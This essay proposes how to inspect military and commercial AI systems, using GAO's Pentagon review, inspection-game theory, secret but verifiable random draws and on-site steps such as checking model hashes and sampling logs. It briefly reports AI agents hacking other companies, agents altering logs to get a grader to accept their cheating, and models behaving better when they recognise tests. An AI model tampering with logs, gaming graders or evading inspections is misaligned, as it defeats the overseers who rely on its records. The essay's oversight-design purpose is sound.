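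The survey asked about the department's six "responsible AI" tenets, which cover matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said no requirements for their system matched the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while the other seven said someone would. Six had identified risks in operational use and four had not.

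These answers do not describe violations. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told Eisner, "it's not a department instruction". Inspectors could likewise establish that nobody monitors a system, but its commander would not be in violation unless a binding rule required monitoring.

GAO cautioned that its findings, including the 40 per cent of AI systems in its sample that lacked matching requirements, do not apply to the Pentagon as a whole. It selected which of the department's components to study instead of drawing systems at random from a complete list, so components with unusually good or bad practices may be over-represented. The answers also came from officials involved in the projects and date from the summer of 2025, before the department's push for faster adoption in January 2026.

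Even a random sample of ten would have been too small. If GAO had drawn ten of the 378 listed cases at random and found four without matching requirements, the 95 per cent confidence interval would have run from about 12 to 74 per cent, or roughly 45 to 280 cases. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points would take about 77 cases. The result would still not cover systems missing from the list.

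Two of the comments GAO collected are more useful for choosing targets. A Marine Corps response said that the department's responsible-AI tools were not available in the classified environment. An Air Force response said that contractors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. The military therefore has trouble checking its own systems when they run on classified networks or come from contractors, and an outside inspection might find the most in those cases.

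Neither GAO nor the Pentagon could currently carry out these inspections on the necessary scale. GAO's review took two years, though a visit to check a few settings would be much quicker. Bot Mutiny reports that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

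### What could go wrong, and where to look

An inventory also has to settle what counts as one entry. Maven, the Pentagon's flagship system for finding objects in images and video, could be a single use case, several models, or many installations at different headquarters. If it is one entry, it has the same chance of selection as a tool that only one office uses. The most useful unit of inspection depends on where a failure is likely to arise:

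| Target | Typical failure | Unit of inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The weapon attacks the wrong target before anyone can stop it | Military unit that operates the weapon |
| Targeting and decision support | Staff approve a bad recommendation | Deployment at one headquarters |
| Intelligence analysis | An error spreads through later reports | Model version and the data it receives |
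| Commercial models on classified networks | Someone weakens a safeguard or extends the permitted uses | Deployment on one network |
| Contractors' development sites | Someone falsifies test results, or steals or alters data | Site |
| Back-office tools | Staff expose personal data or rely on a wrong answer | Office, with a sample of its users |

Automated air defence shows why inspectors should visit military units as well as developers. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew. Patriot was not AI in the modern sense, but its computer had classified the jet as a missile. A British board of inquiry found that the system's criteria for recognising missiles were too broad, because they covered types from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq. A factory check might have missed this because the criteria were wrong for that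 particular war, but an inspector at the battery could have compared them with the threat it faced.

The danger of decision-support systems lies in how people use their recommendations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Pentagon strategy documents emphasise that military leaders and authorised staff remain responsible for decisions. To check whether these people are making the decisions themselves, inspectors would need a headquarters' records of how long officers spent on each recommendation and how often they rejected one. One headquarters might use the same software carefully and another carelessly, so a good result at the first would be weak evidence about the second.

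Errors in intelligence analysis may stay hidden longer. An analyst might copy a model's mistaken identification of a building into a report, and others might then cite that report without knowing where the claim came from. Inspectors could take a random sample of finished reports and trace their claims back to the model version and images behind them.

For a commercial model, the entry should combine the model version, the network and the safeguards in force there. "OpenAI's model" would be too broad, because the company could supply the same model to two networks with different settings. One weakness at a contractor's site can affect many systems. For example, an intruder who altered training data there could affect every weapon built using that data. In 2020, the DoD Inspector General found security lapses at contractors' sites, including a failure to check regularly for viruses and unusual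 network activity.

Back-office tools include software that predicts when equipment will need maintenance and software that matches people's skills to jobs. They are the easiest systems to inspect, and most of their mistakes are minor. But some tools with this label can make serious mistakes. In 2020 the Marine Corps was developing a personnel tool to identify marines at risk of suicide. If it overlooked someone, that person might not get help in time.

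### Setting higher rates

The first reason to inspect a system more often is that it can be lethal. A separate reason is that its mistakes may be irreversible, even when they aren't lethal. A clerk can cancel a wrong order for spare parts, but nobody can call back a missile after launch or make an informant's name secret again after it leaks.

Inspectors should judge human control by what happens in practice. A manual may require an officer to approve every target, but an officer who approves 80 recommendations an hour has 45 seconds for each. Inspectors should treat such a system as having weak human control and visit it more often than one whose users have time to investigate.

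Frequent updates also justify more visits, because each update makes the last inspection less informative. The inventory should therefore record the date of each update so that inspectors know which systems have changed.

Past incidents are harder to use fairly, because a unit that reports its mistakes would attract more inspections than one that hides them. The inspectorate could give more weight to incidents it discovers itself than to those a unit reports promptly.

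It would be safer to let lethality and reversibility set a minimum inspection rate, and allow the other three criteria only to raise it, than to add up points for all five. Suppose each criterion scores from 0 to 2. An autonomous missile that is highly lethal, irreversible and under weak human control, but seldom updated and free of incidents, would score 6. A planning chatbot that scores 1 on each of the first three criteria, but is updated often and has had several minor incidents, would score 7. If total points set the inspection rate, the inspectorate would visit the chatbot more often than the missile.

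### Keeping low-risk systems in the draw

Systems labelled low-risk should still have some chance of inspection, because otherwise nobody would check the label again. This may seem wasteful if it means inspecting a tool that schedules truck repairs while armed drones remain uninspected. But the label could be wrong from the start, since the person who assigns it will often be the system's owner, who has an interest in fewer inspections. It could also become wrong as uses change. A program that staff bought to summarise supply reports might, a year later, be summarising intelligence for a strike.

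Inspectors could detect a widespread problem with a few visits. Suppose the inventory holds 300 systems labelled low-risk, and one in ten of those labels is wrong. If inspectors visit nine of these systems at random and always recognise a wrong label, their chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61 per cent. The visits could be short, since checking what a tool does and who uses it takes less time than a full examination. They also let inspectors estimate violations across the whole inventory, including low-risk systems.

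### Defence first, or powerful models everywhere

The case for inspecting defence systems first is that their failures can kill people and they receive little other scrutiny. Civilian AI law largely excludes them, and secrecy removes informal checks. Customers of a commercial chatbot can complain publicly when it fails, and journalists can test it, but users of a classified targeting tool may commit a crime by describing its faults. A defence ministry could also begin inspections on its own authority by ordering its units to admit inspectors. The need is growing. Eisner reports that in September 2026 Hegseth announced a new command focused on autonomous weapons, including drones.

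Others would give powerful civilian models equal priority, with good reason. Companies develop the most capable models mainly for civilian customers, and a flaw in one can reach hospitals, banks and armies. The incidents in which AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other companies began in commercial laboratories. An inspectorate that looked only at military users would find such a flaw late and might be unable to fix it, because only the developer can retrain the model. Civilian inspections would also be easier to start, since most would not require security clearances.

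Civilian and defence systems are difficult to separate. The Pentagon wants new models so quickly that a purely civilian one could be helping to plan military operations a month later. Defining defence systems by their customer would miss a civilian mapping service whose data ends up in a targeting system, while a definition based on the model would count every office that uses a popular chatbot as a defence site if the military used the same model.

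Two linked inventories would deal with much of this. One would list models and their developers, and the other would list military deployments and the model each one uses. Civilian inspectors could examine the model at the company, while cleared inspectors checked its settings and uses on the classified network. If the civilian team found a serious flaw, the second inventory would show which units were affected without revealing them to the company. Under this arrangement, it would make sense to start with lethal systems and the commercial models on classified networks, and to inspect those models' developers at the same time.

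### Incident reports and for-cause inspections

Random inspections are a slow way to find faults that a system's users already know about. A proposed incident-reporting programme for the Pentagon's AI would give inspectors a reason to visit as soon as something went wrong, but it has not become law.

If Congress adopts an incident-reporting programme, the definition of an incident will matter a great deal. Suppose a target-recognition tool marks a school bus as a military vehicle and an operator notices in time to prevent harm. A programme that covered only deaths and damage would miss this warning, and the next operator may be less careful. The reports should also go to an office outside the unit's chain of command, because a commander may be reluctant to forward evidence of a failure they are responsible for.

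Reporting also depends on monitoring. If nobody checks a system's outputs after deployment, most of its errors will never be reported. Three of GAO's ten respondents could not rule out such a lack of checks. Well-run units might appear to have the most incidents because they look for them, so a lack of reports should not exempt a unit from the random draw.

Enforcement can also discourage honest reporting. American pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, with some protection from penalties, because aviation officials decided that learning about mistakes was worth more than punishing all of them. If every report from a military unit led to an unannounced inspection, units would soon report less. The Pentagon could reserve for-cause inspections for serious incidents and for problems that recur across several units, and count a prompt report in the unit's favour. Inspectors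 should also exclude the results of for-cause inspections from any estimate of how common violations are.

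## How to choose sites and dates that cannot be predicted

Once inspectors have an inventory, they have to decide how many systems to visit, how to divide the visits between high-risk and low-risk systems, and when to go. These choices are simple to calculate if violators ignore the inspectors, but harder if violators study the inspectors' habits and plan around them. Game theorists have worked on the harder problem since the arms control talks of the 1960s.

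### The chance of catching a violation

Suppose an inventory lists n systems and inspectors draw m of them each cycle, with an equal chance for each. If they visit a system in violation, they notice the violation with probability d, so they detect a given violation in any one cycle with probability dm/n. If the violation continues for c cycles and the cycles are independent, inspectors miss it every time with probability (1 − dm/n)ᶜ and catch it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − dm/n)ᶜ.

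Suppose a defence ministry has 200 AI systems, and its inspectors visit 20 a year and notice 70 per cent of the violations at the systems they visit. Their chance of catching a particular violation is 0.7 × 20/200, or 7 per cent a year. After three years, about 80 per cent of continuing violations (0.93³) would still be undetected.

Even this is somewhat optimistic, because the formula assumes that the violation lasts. If a unit switches off a safeguard for one month and leaves no trace, inspectors who come on a random day of the year have a one in twelve chance of arriving while it is off. The yearly detection probability then falls from 7 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. Doubling the number of visits would raise it only to 1.2 per cent, whereas logs that the unit could not alter would restore most of the original 7 per cent.

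Random visits are better at revealing that violations are common than at catching any particular one. Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, worked out how many precincts officials should check after an election to detect tampering. If 10 of 400 precincts are corrupt, officials must check 103 precincts for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one corrupt one. His rule of thumb is to check enough precincts to find three corrupt ones on average, which here means 120. He warns that a flat rule such as "check 1 per cent" has no general statistical justification, because a small sample can easily miss a small number of bad cases.

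By the same reasoning, the ministry's 20 visits would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation only if about 39 or more of its 200 systems were in violation. Even if inspectors noticed every violation in the systems they visited, about 27 systems would have to be in violation to give the same chance. A year without findings would therefore be good evidence against widespread violations but very weak evidence against occasional ones.

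### Sharing visits between high-risk and low-risk systems

The ministry could instead class 40 of its systems as high-risk, using criteria such as lethality, and give them 15 of the 20 visits. The other 160 systems would share the remaining five.

| | All 200 systems, uniform draw | 40 high-risk systems | 160 low-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits a year | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Chance of a visit in a year | 10% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
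| Chance of detection in a year | 7% | 26% | 2.2% |
| Chance of detection in three years | 20% | 60% | 6% |

The weighted draw triples the three-year detection probability for the high-risk systems and cuts it by about two-thirds for the rest. Suppose one system in ten is in violation, with 4 violations among the high-risk systems and 16 among the others. Over three years, a uniform draw would catch an average of about 0.8 high-risk violations and 3.1 low-risk ones, while the weighted draw would catch 2.4 high-risk and 1.0 low-risk. The total falls from 3.9 to 3.4 because inspectors spend more of their time returning to the same 40 systems. The weighted draw is still better if a high-risk violation does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a low-risk one. That is surely true of a violation in a targeting tool compared with one in a program that schedules repairs.

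Repeat visits may also achieve less than the table suggests. The formula assumes that each visit has an independent chance of finding the violation, but inspectors who overlook a hidden setting once may overlook it again for the same reason. If they always found 70 per cent of violations and never found the other 30 per cent, the three-year figure for high-risk systems would be 53 per cent instead of 60. Varying the inspection team and its methods would help.

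The ministry would also know much less about its low-risk systems. If the five visits there found nothing, the result would be compatible with violations at up to 45 per cent of the 160 systems, even if inspectors never missed a violation. Anyone estimating the overall violation rate would have to weight the results, because each low-risk visit would represent 32 systems and each high-risk visit fewer than three.

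Violators may also move to wherever inspections are rare. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study an authority that commits to different audit rates for different categories of claim, such as applications for benefits. People who decide to cheat all choose the category where the payment minus the expected penalty is largest. In the ministry's case, a high-risk system is 12 times as likely to be visited as a low-risk one. The same penalty would deter violations equally in both groups only if a high-risk violation were worth 12 times as much to the violator. If it were worth less, cheating would be more tempting in the low-risk group.

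Inspectors must also choose between many short visits and fewer long ones. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, a game-theoretic study of two inspected parties, found that the better choice depends on how detection improves with effort. It recommends concentrating on one party, chosen at random, if each extra unit of effort improves detection more than the last, and dividing the effort between both if each unit improves it less.

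Suppose inspectors have two days to cover two headquarters. On a classified network, they might spend most of the first day getting access, so that they would detect 20 per cent of violations in a one-day visit and 60 per cent in a two-day visit. If they spent both days at one headquarters chosen at random, they would have a 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation at a given headquarters, compared with 20 per cent if they spent a day at each. But if they could detect 50 per cent of violations in one day and only 70 per cent in two, a day at each would be better, with a 50 per cent chance of detection compared with 35 per cent.

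### When a violation stops paying

So far the violator has chosen only where to cheat. In the basic inspection game, the violator also chooses whether to cheat. Cheating gains the violator b, even if it is detected, but detection leads to a loss of F. If the inspection rate is p and an inspection detects a violation with probability d, the expected gain from cheating is b − pdF. This falls to zero when p reaches b/(dF), and above that rate the violator expects to lose by cheating.

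If the penalty is ten times the gain and inspectors notice 70 per cent of violations, the threshold is 1/(0.7 × 10), or about 14 per cent a year. The ministry's uniform draw, at 10 per cent, is below this threshold and would deter violations only if the penalty were more than 14 times the gain. Under the weighted draw, a penalty of four times the gain would be enough for high-risk systems, but low-risk ones would need about 46 times the gain.

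Penalties that large may be hard to impose within a defence ministry. Fining a military unit mostly moves public money within the government, and withdrawing its AI system may hurt the country's defence more than it hurts the commander who broke the rules. Penalties for the individuals responsible, such as a lost promotion, would probably work better. A contractor has more to lose, because the ministry can end its contract.

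Because visits cost money, the inspectorate must also choose whether to inspect. If it inspected every system all the time, every unit would comply and the visits would seem wasteful. But if it then stopped, units would start to cheat and it would want to resume. Any fixed course by one side gives the other a reason to change, so in equilibrium both randomise.

The probabilities follow from making each side indifferent between its two options. A unit is indifferent between complying and cheating when the inspection rate is b/(dF). If a visit costs the inspectorate k and catching a violation prevents harm worth H, inspectors are indifferent between visiting and not visiting when the violation rate is k/(dH). With d = 0.7, k = 1 and H = 25, that rate is 1/(0.7 × 25), or about 5.7 per cent.

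The violation rate in this equilibrium does not depend on the penalty. If the ministry doubled the penalty from 10 to 20 times the gain, inspectors could reduce their inspection rate from about 14 to 7 per cent and still leave units indifferent. Violations would stay at 5.7 per cent, because that rate depends only on the inspectors' costs and benefits.

In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), the political scientist George Tsebelis used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a thinking opponent as part of nature. Someone deciding whether to go out can take the chance of rain as given, but a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who respond to how drivers behave. Tsebelis (1990) concluded that harsher penalties have no effect on crime at equilibrium under a wide variety of conditions.

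Tsebelis's argument assumes that inspectors freely adjust their effort, and critics have questioned how well it describes real enforcement. *Does Punishment Matter?* revised the game using studies made mainly in Britain and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all, although rewards for obeying the law were a more certain way to reduce it. An inspectorate with a fixed budget for 20 visits would presumably make all 20 whatever the penalty, so a harsher penalty would deter more violations. The argument is more worrying over several years, because a legislature that sees few violations may cut the inspection budget.

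In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the same game to one AI system that answers questions and another that decides whether to audit the answers. In their equilibrium, the audit rate equals the first system's gain from misbehaving divided by the difference between its reward and its punishment. This is b/F for an auditor that misses nothing. The share of good answers depends only on the auditor's own rewards and costs. Agarwal and colleagues vary the rewards during training because, they note, players who adjust gradually do not generally settle at this equilibrium. Military units and inspectors also learn gradually, so their behaviour might swing around the predicted rates for years.

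### Announcing the rate in advance

An inspectorate can do better by announcing its inspection rate and committing to it. If the threshold is about 14 per cent, it could promise to inspect 15 per cent of systems a year. A violation would then bring a gain of 1 and an expected loss of 0.15 × 0.7 × 10, or 1.05, so a rational unit would comply. For 200 systems, this would take 30 visits a year, one or two more than in the equilibrium without a promise, and would in theory eliminate about 11 violations.

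Game theorists call this inspector leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) traces it to work by Michael Maschler in 1966, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, considers it a natural fit for inspections. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extends it to inspections that can produce false alarms. The paper assumes that the inspector tells the inspected party its procedures in advance, and finds that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party then obeys the rules.

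Once an inspectorate can commit itself to an inspection rate, harsher penalties become useful again, because they lower the rate needed to make units comply. Das and colleagues proved that, in their model, a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never leaves the authority worse off.

The promise is hard to keep because, if it works, inspectors will find almost nothing, and a finance ministry will ask why it is paying for them. Setting a minimum number of visits in law would make the commitment more credible, as would letting outsiders check that inspectors had carried out the draw as promised.

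A model of AI audits also provides some evidence on disclosure. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) examine how a regulator should check that AI companies have removed the influence of deleted personal data from their models. They prove that the regulator gets better value by disclosing how intensively it will audit than by hiding this. In their experiments, disclosure benefited both the regulator and the company. These results apply to disclosing the audit policy, not to publishing the dates of audits.

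A higher inspection rate can be worse, even with an unlimited budget, because inspectors sometimes accuse the innocent. If the promised rate deters everyone, every violation they report will be a false alarm. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) found that welfare is highest when checks are just strict enough to deter cheating. It also found that an organisation that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm prefers lighter penalties and more checks. This is a good reason for a ministry to pay for more visits before it increases the penalties.

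### The danger of a used-up quota

Promising a set number of visits creates a problem if the inspected party can count them. Dresher's RAND paper, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, analyses this situation for an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests, within a fixed period.

The smallest interesting case has one inspection and three months. In this example, inspectors always notice a violation in progress, the unit wants to cheat once, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from cheating. If the inspection is equally likely in each month, the unit can wait for the visit and cheat safely afterwards. It would have no safe month left only if the visit came in the last month, so it could expect two-thirds of the full gain.

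Under von Stengel's formulas, the inspector should visit in the first month with probability 1/4. If there is no visit that month, the probability for the second month should be 1/3, and if there is still no visit, the inspector must come in the third. The overall chances of a visit in each month are therefore 25, 25 and 50 per cent. This cuts the unit's expected gain to half, because waiting for an early visit is now less likely to succeed.

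The unit still has the advantage. Maschler's form of commitment helps only while the inspector has visits left, and after the last one the unit can cheat without risk. For AI inspections, the obvious remedy is not to give each site its own quota. If 20 visits cover 200 systems and the inspectorate keeps the running total secret, no unit can tell whether any visits remain. Von Stengel proved that the best schedule in this kind of game does not depend on how many violations have already succeeded, so inspectors do not need to know what they have missed.

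### Which timing rules leave a safe period

Ordinary schedules have the same weakness. If visits come every 12 months, a unit knows after each one that it won't be inspected again for almost a year. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, call the result "window dressing", because the incentive to behave well is strong just before a visit and weak just after it. In the field experiment *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), fish vendors hid illegal fish far more often when visits were both frequent and predictable.

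Random selection can still leave units with a safe period. Suppose the ministry draws 20 of its 200 systems each year and does not repeat any until it has visited them all. A unit inspected in the first year is then safe from inspection for at least the next nine. For units not yet inspected, the chance rises from 10 per cent in the first year to certainty in the tenth, so the last 20 can prepare. Over three years, this rule would catch a given violation slightly more often than independent yearly draws, 21 per cent against just under 20, but only if units did not change their behaviour in response.

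If a system has the same chance of a visit every day, the date of the last visit does not help anyone predict the next. For a system visited once a year on average, that chance is 1 in 365. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) calls such a plan "memoryless" and shows how to build one into a staff roster. Its scheduling program rejects a roster if a statistical test finds that the gaps between visits differ too much from those a constant chance would produce. Such a test would be worthwhile even if the dates were drawn at random, because holidays and travel budgets can reintroduce a pattern.

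| Timing rule | Safe period after a visit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Every 12 months | Almost a year | Units can prepare for every visit |
| One random date in each calendar year | Until 31 December | An early visit leaves most of the year unguarded |
| Random draw without repeats until all systems have had a visit | Until the cycle ends: at least nine years for systems visited in the first year of the ministry's ten-year cycle, but less than a year for those visited in the last | Systems left until last know that their turn is coming |
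| Constant chance every day | None | Some systems go unvisited for years |
| Fixed break, then a constant chance | The length of the break | Units can cheat during the break |

If the chance of a visit stays constant and systems average one visit a year, about 37 per cent of them will have none in a given year, and about 14 per cent will have none in two years. A minister may find this hard to defend if one of the unvisited systems has an accident. The ministry could add a deadline by which every system must have had a visit, though units close to the deadline would then know that inspectors were coming. Continuing the random visits after the deadline visit would at least prevent a period in which units knew that no inspector would come.

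Varas and colleagues found that the best timing depends on what the regulator wants. If it mainly wants firms to behave well, the cheapest method is to keep the chance of inspection constant over time. If it mainly wants information, reviews at fixed intervals are better, because it learns little by returning before anything has had time to change. If it wants both, it should leave each firm alone for a fixed period after a visit, then inspect some firms as soon as that period ends and the rest at random, with a constant chance of inspection from then on.

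An inspection holiday lasting months would be risky for AI systems because the models change so often. It would be safer to end the holiday as soon as anyone changes the model, its safeguards or its permitted uses. A unit that secretly changed a setting would not report it, so there should be a small chance of a visit even during the holiday.

Random timing can also lose its advantage if units report their own violations. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models a regulator that wants firms both to comply and to admit when they have not. In the model, regular inspections produce the most compliance, and the regulator suspends them while a firm is reporting a problem. This approach may suit faults that a unit has little reason to hide, such as an AI model becoming less accurate. It would suit deliberate violations less well, unless the ministry could make admitting them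 more attractive than hiding them.

### A simulation of secret and disclosed dates

Burnat and Davidson (2026) tested the value of secrecy in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*. In their simulation, a company reports a figure every six months for six years, making 12 rounds, and can either report honestly or exaggerate the figure by five percentage points. An auditor checks four randomly chosen rounds. The researchers ran the simulation 30 times, using only synthetic data.

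When the company knew in advance which four of the twelve rounds would be audited, it reported honestly in those four and exaggerated in the other eight, so the auditor never caught it. Choosing the rounds at random made no difference, because the company had seen the results of the draw.

When the dates were secret, the researchers tried two simple strategies. One company exaggerated in every round, and the other guessed which rounds the auditor would check and was honest only in those. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs, usually within the first few rounds.

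These results largely follow from how the researchers set up the simulation. The auditor knew the true figure, and a five-point exaggeration was large enough that any audit of a full-sized sample would expose it. If the guessing company also picked four rounds, its chance of covering all four audits was 1 in 495, so it was almost bound to be caught. The simulation shows how much a violator gains from knowing the dates, but it cannot be used to predict how often real inspectors would catch real companies. It also does not show whether secrecy would have deterred the company, because Burnat and Davidson gave it no costs or profits to weigh.

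Being caught did not change the company's behaviour either. In the unaudited rounds, the company that always exaggerated did as much misreporting as the company that knew the audit dates. In practice, inspectors would have to follow a finding with a correction and a return visit.

In a further test, the company based its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000. This widened the auditor's margin of error from about 3 points to almost 10, so the five-point exaggeration passed every audit, whatever the timing. An auditor who insisted on at least 500 cases caught it at the first check. In another test, the auditor began checking every round after a suspicious result. A company that knew the auditor's starting schedule reported honestly in the scheduled rounds, so it never aroused suspicion or triggered the extra checks.

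### A draw that stays secret and can be checked later

A random draw that nobody outside the inspectorate sees is hard to trust, because an official could spare a friendly contractor, or keep sending inspectors to an unpopular one, and claim the choice was random. A public lottery would prevent this, but it would also warn sites of upcoming inspections.

Cryptography offers a practical answer. It relies on a hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data that reveals nothing useful about a long random number and would no longer match if anyone altered the data. The draw could work as follows:

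1. Before the year begins, the inspectorate fixes the inventory and the rules of the draw. It also picks a long secret random number. It publishes the rules, with hashes of the inventory and the secret number.
2. Each morning, a source that the inspectorate does not control, such as a national lottery, produces a new public random number.
3. A program combines the public number with the secret one to decide whether there will be a visit that day and, if so, to which system.
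4. After the year ends, the inspectorate reveals the secret number. Checkers confirm that it matches the published hash and run the program again to see whether inspectors went where the draw sent them.

The inspectorate fixes its secret number before the public numbers used in the draw exist, so it cannot steer the result, and its staff cannot leak next week's destination because nobody can calculate it yet. Units cannot predict a visit because they do not know the secret number.

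The same program can give the high-risk systems their larger share of visits. Each of the 40 would have 12 tickets in the draw, and each of the other 160 would have one. The high-risk group would then hold 480 of 640 tickets, or three-quarters, which matches 15 visits out of 20. To average 20 visits a year, the program would order a visit on about one day in 18. All tickets would go back in after every draw, so no system would have a safe period. The number of visits would vary, usually between 11 and 29 a year, and the inspectorate would need spare staff for the busy years.

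Some cheating would still be possible. An inspectorate could carry out the draw honestly and then cancel an awkward visit, claiming that the team was ill. It should log every visit the program selects and give a reason for each one it misses. An official who knew the secret number could work out the day's destination as soon as the public number appeared and warn the unit. Splitting the secret number between two officials, so that the program needs both parts, would make this harder.

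A military inventory is itself secret, so the ministry could publish only its hash and let a few cleared people outside the inspectorate, such as the staff of a parliamentary committee, check the draw afterwards. The ministry should add random characters to the inventory before hashing it. Otherwise, a foreign intelligence service that already knew most of the entries could keep guessing the rest until it found a list with the same hash.

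## What inspectors would do at a laboratory, contractor or military unit

Suppose a random draw selects a military headquarters where staff use a commercial language model to recommend targets, and five inspectors arrive the same morning. No government appears to have published a procedure for such a visit. But outside evaluators have already tried many of the steps it would involve at commercial AI companies, with the companies' consent, and most of those steps could work at a headquarters or a contractor's site.

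### Getting in and preserving the records

The inspectors need a written authorisation that names the site, the system and the records they may see, and cites the law, ministerial order or contract that obliges the host to admit them. Without such an obligation, the host could end the visit at any time. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, raises this objection to METR's work at Anthropic, where the company could revoke any authority METR has.

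Guards have to be able to tell inspectors from spies, because a convincing forged letter could get an intruder into the most sensitive rooms on the site. They could call the ministry on a number they already hold and check the visitors' names against a standing list of cleared inspectors. These checks have to be quick, because an administrator might need only five minutes to switch a disabled safeguard back on, and could do so while inspectors waited an hour at the gate.

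The order to preserve records should take effect as soon as inspectors arrive at the gate. It would forbid staff to delete or alter logs and settings, and require them to turn off any automatic deletion. If a cloud provider holds some of the logs, another inspector should deliver the same order to the provider at the same time. The order cannot recover records that staff had already deleted or never kept.

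AI systems, as well as people, might tamper with logs. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's agents tried to do this during the Hugging Face incident, as part of an effort to get a scoring program to accept their cheating. Logs are much stronger evidence if neither the users nor the AI system can change them.

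### Confirming which system is running

To confirm that the headquarters is running the approved model, inspectors calculate the hash of the model file with their own software and compare it with the hash the ministry recorded when it approved the model. If the two match, nobody has changed the file. If the headquarters reaches its model through the cloud, the file is in the supplier's data centre and another inspector has to check it there. A dishonest administrator could also present the approved file while connecting users to a different model, so inspectors should trace a live request from an officer's screen to the machine that answers it.

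An unchanged model may still behave differently if the software around it changes. Brundage and colleagues give examples such as a new tool, a looser filter, or a rule that sends some users' requests to another model at certain times of day. Inspectors would need a full export of the settings to see which safeguards are off, and a history of changes that administrators cannot edit to see which were off earlier.

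At a laboratory, inspectors are more likely to examine the wrong model. Companies run many models at once, including research versions, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A good report on the best-known model could mislead outsiders about the rest. Inspectors should ask for a list of every model in use, compare it with records of computing power, and pick several at random. Companies can let outsiders examine unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning.

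### Sampling logs and decisions

The inspectors then draw a random sample from the log of the tool's recommendations. They need the complete log and someone who can explain the entries. If officers broke the rules in 1 per cent of cases, a sample of 300 from 10,000 recommendations would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one violation. The chance would fall to about 26 per cent if they broke the rules in only 0.1 per cent of cases. Because the sample would probably miss violations this rare, inspectors should also read every entry that preceded a reported civilian death.

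For each entry in the log, inspectors would check what the tool recommended, what evidence the officer opened and how long the decision took. If the officer approved a recommendation in eight seconds without opening an image, that would suggest the officer trusted the tool without checking the evidence. But the officer might have been watching the same building for hours, which the log would not record. The log may also be incomplete. If the supplier billed for 10,400 requests and the log holds only 10,000, the unit would need to explain the missing 400.

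At a contractor's site, inspectors could rerun a sample of the tests that the contractor reported to the ministry, perhaps 20, and compare the results. This could expose invented results, but small differences would prove little because language models do not always give the same answer to the same question.

### Tests the host has not seen

A host that knows the test questions can prepare the model for them. In August 2026 Google DeepMind tried a way to prevent this without giving outsiders its model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the questions both went into an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer. The evaluator could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions.

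According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the two sides in the pilot used a hardware check to approve the code before the encrypted questions and weights entered the enclave. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, alone then decrypted and graded the answers to its questions. The pilot ran a lightweight model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in Google's own cloud, so secrecy depended on the hardware check being sound.

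At the headquarters, inspectors could bring invented cases on an encrypted drive and run them on an isolated copy of the tool, to keep invented targets out of real operations. One case might place a school beside an ammunition store, to see whether the tool mentions the school. The results would show how the model handles such cases, though it may behave better when it recognises a test. They would not show how tired officers respond to its advice.

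Inspectors would need new test cases for each visit, since the host might keep the old ones. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep test questions or train on them. They also suggest that auditors plant distinctive data in the tests, so that they could later detect whether a developer had trained a model on them.

### Separate interviews

Interviews can reveal how staff use the system when nobody is checking. METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for a review of Anthropic's risk report in 2025. Key employees know the policy best, but a night-shift operator may know more about what happens when the tool crashes or a commander is impatient. Inspectors should therefore choose some interviewees at random from the duty roster.

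To interview staff, inspectors need a private room, no managers present, and a rule that allows staff to discuss secrets with them. If several people give different answers about who can turn off a filter, inspectors know what to check next. Interviews are less useful when staff have rehearsed their answers or fear for their careers. A commander can easily guess who talked if only one person was on duty on the night in question, so inspectors should also interview people from other shifts.

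### The preliminary finding and the host's reply

Before leaving, the lead inspector should give the commander a short written list of facts, including the version in use, any settings that differed from the approved ones, the log entries that caused concern, and anything the inspectors asked for and did not see. The unit might have ten working days to correct errors in the list. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies be allowed to correct facts and respond to draft conclusions, and that auditors record any objections without letting the company shape the outcome. If the inspectors find an immediate danger, they should report it the same day.

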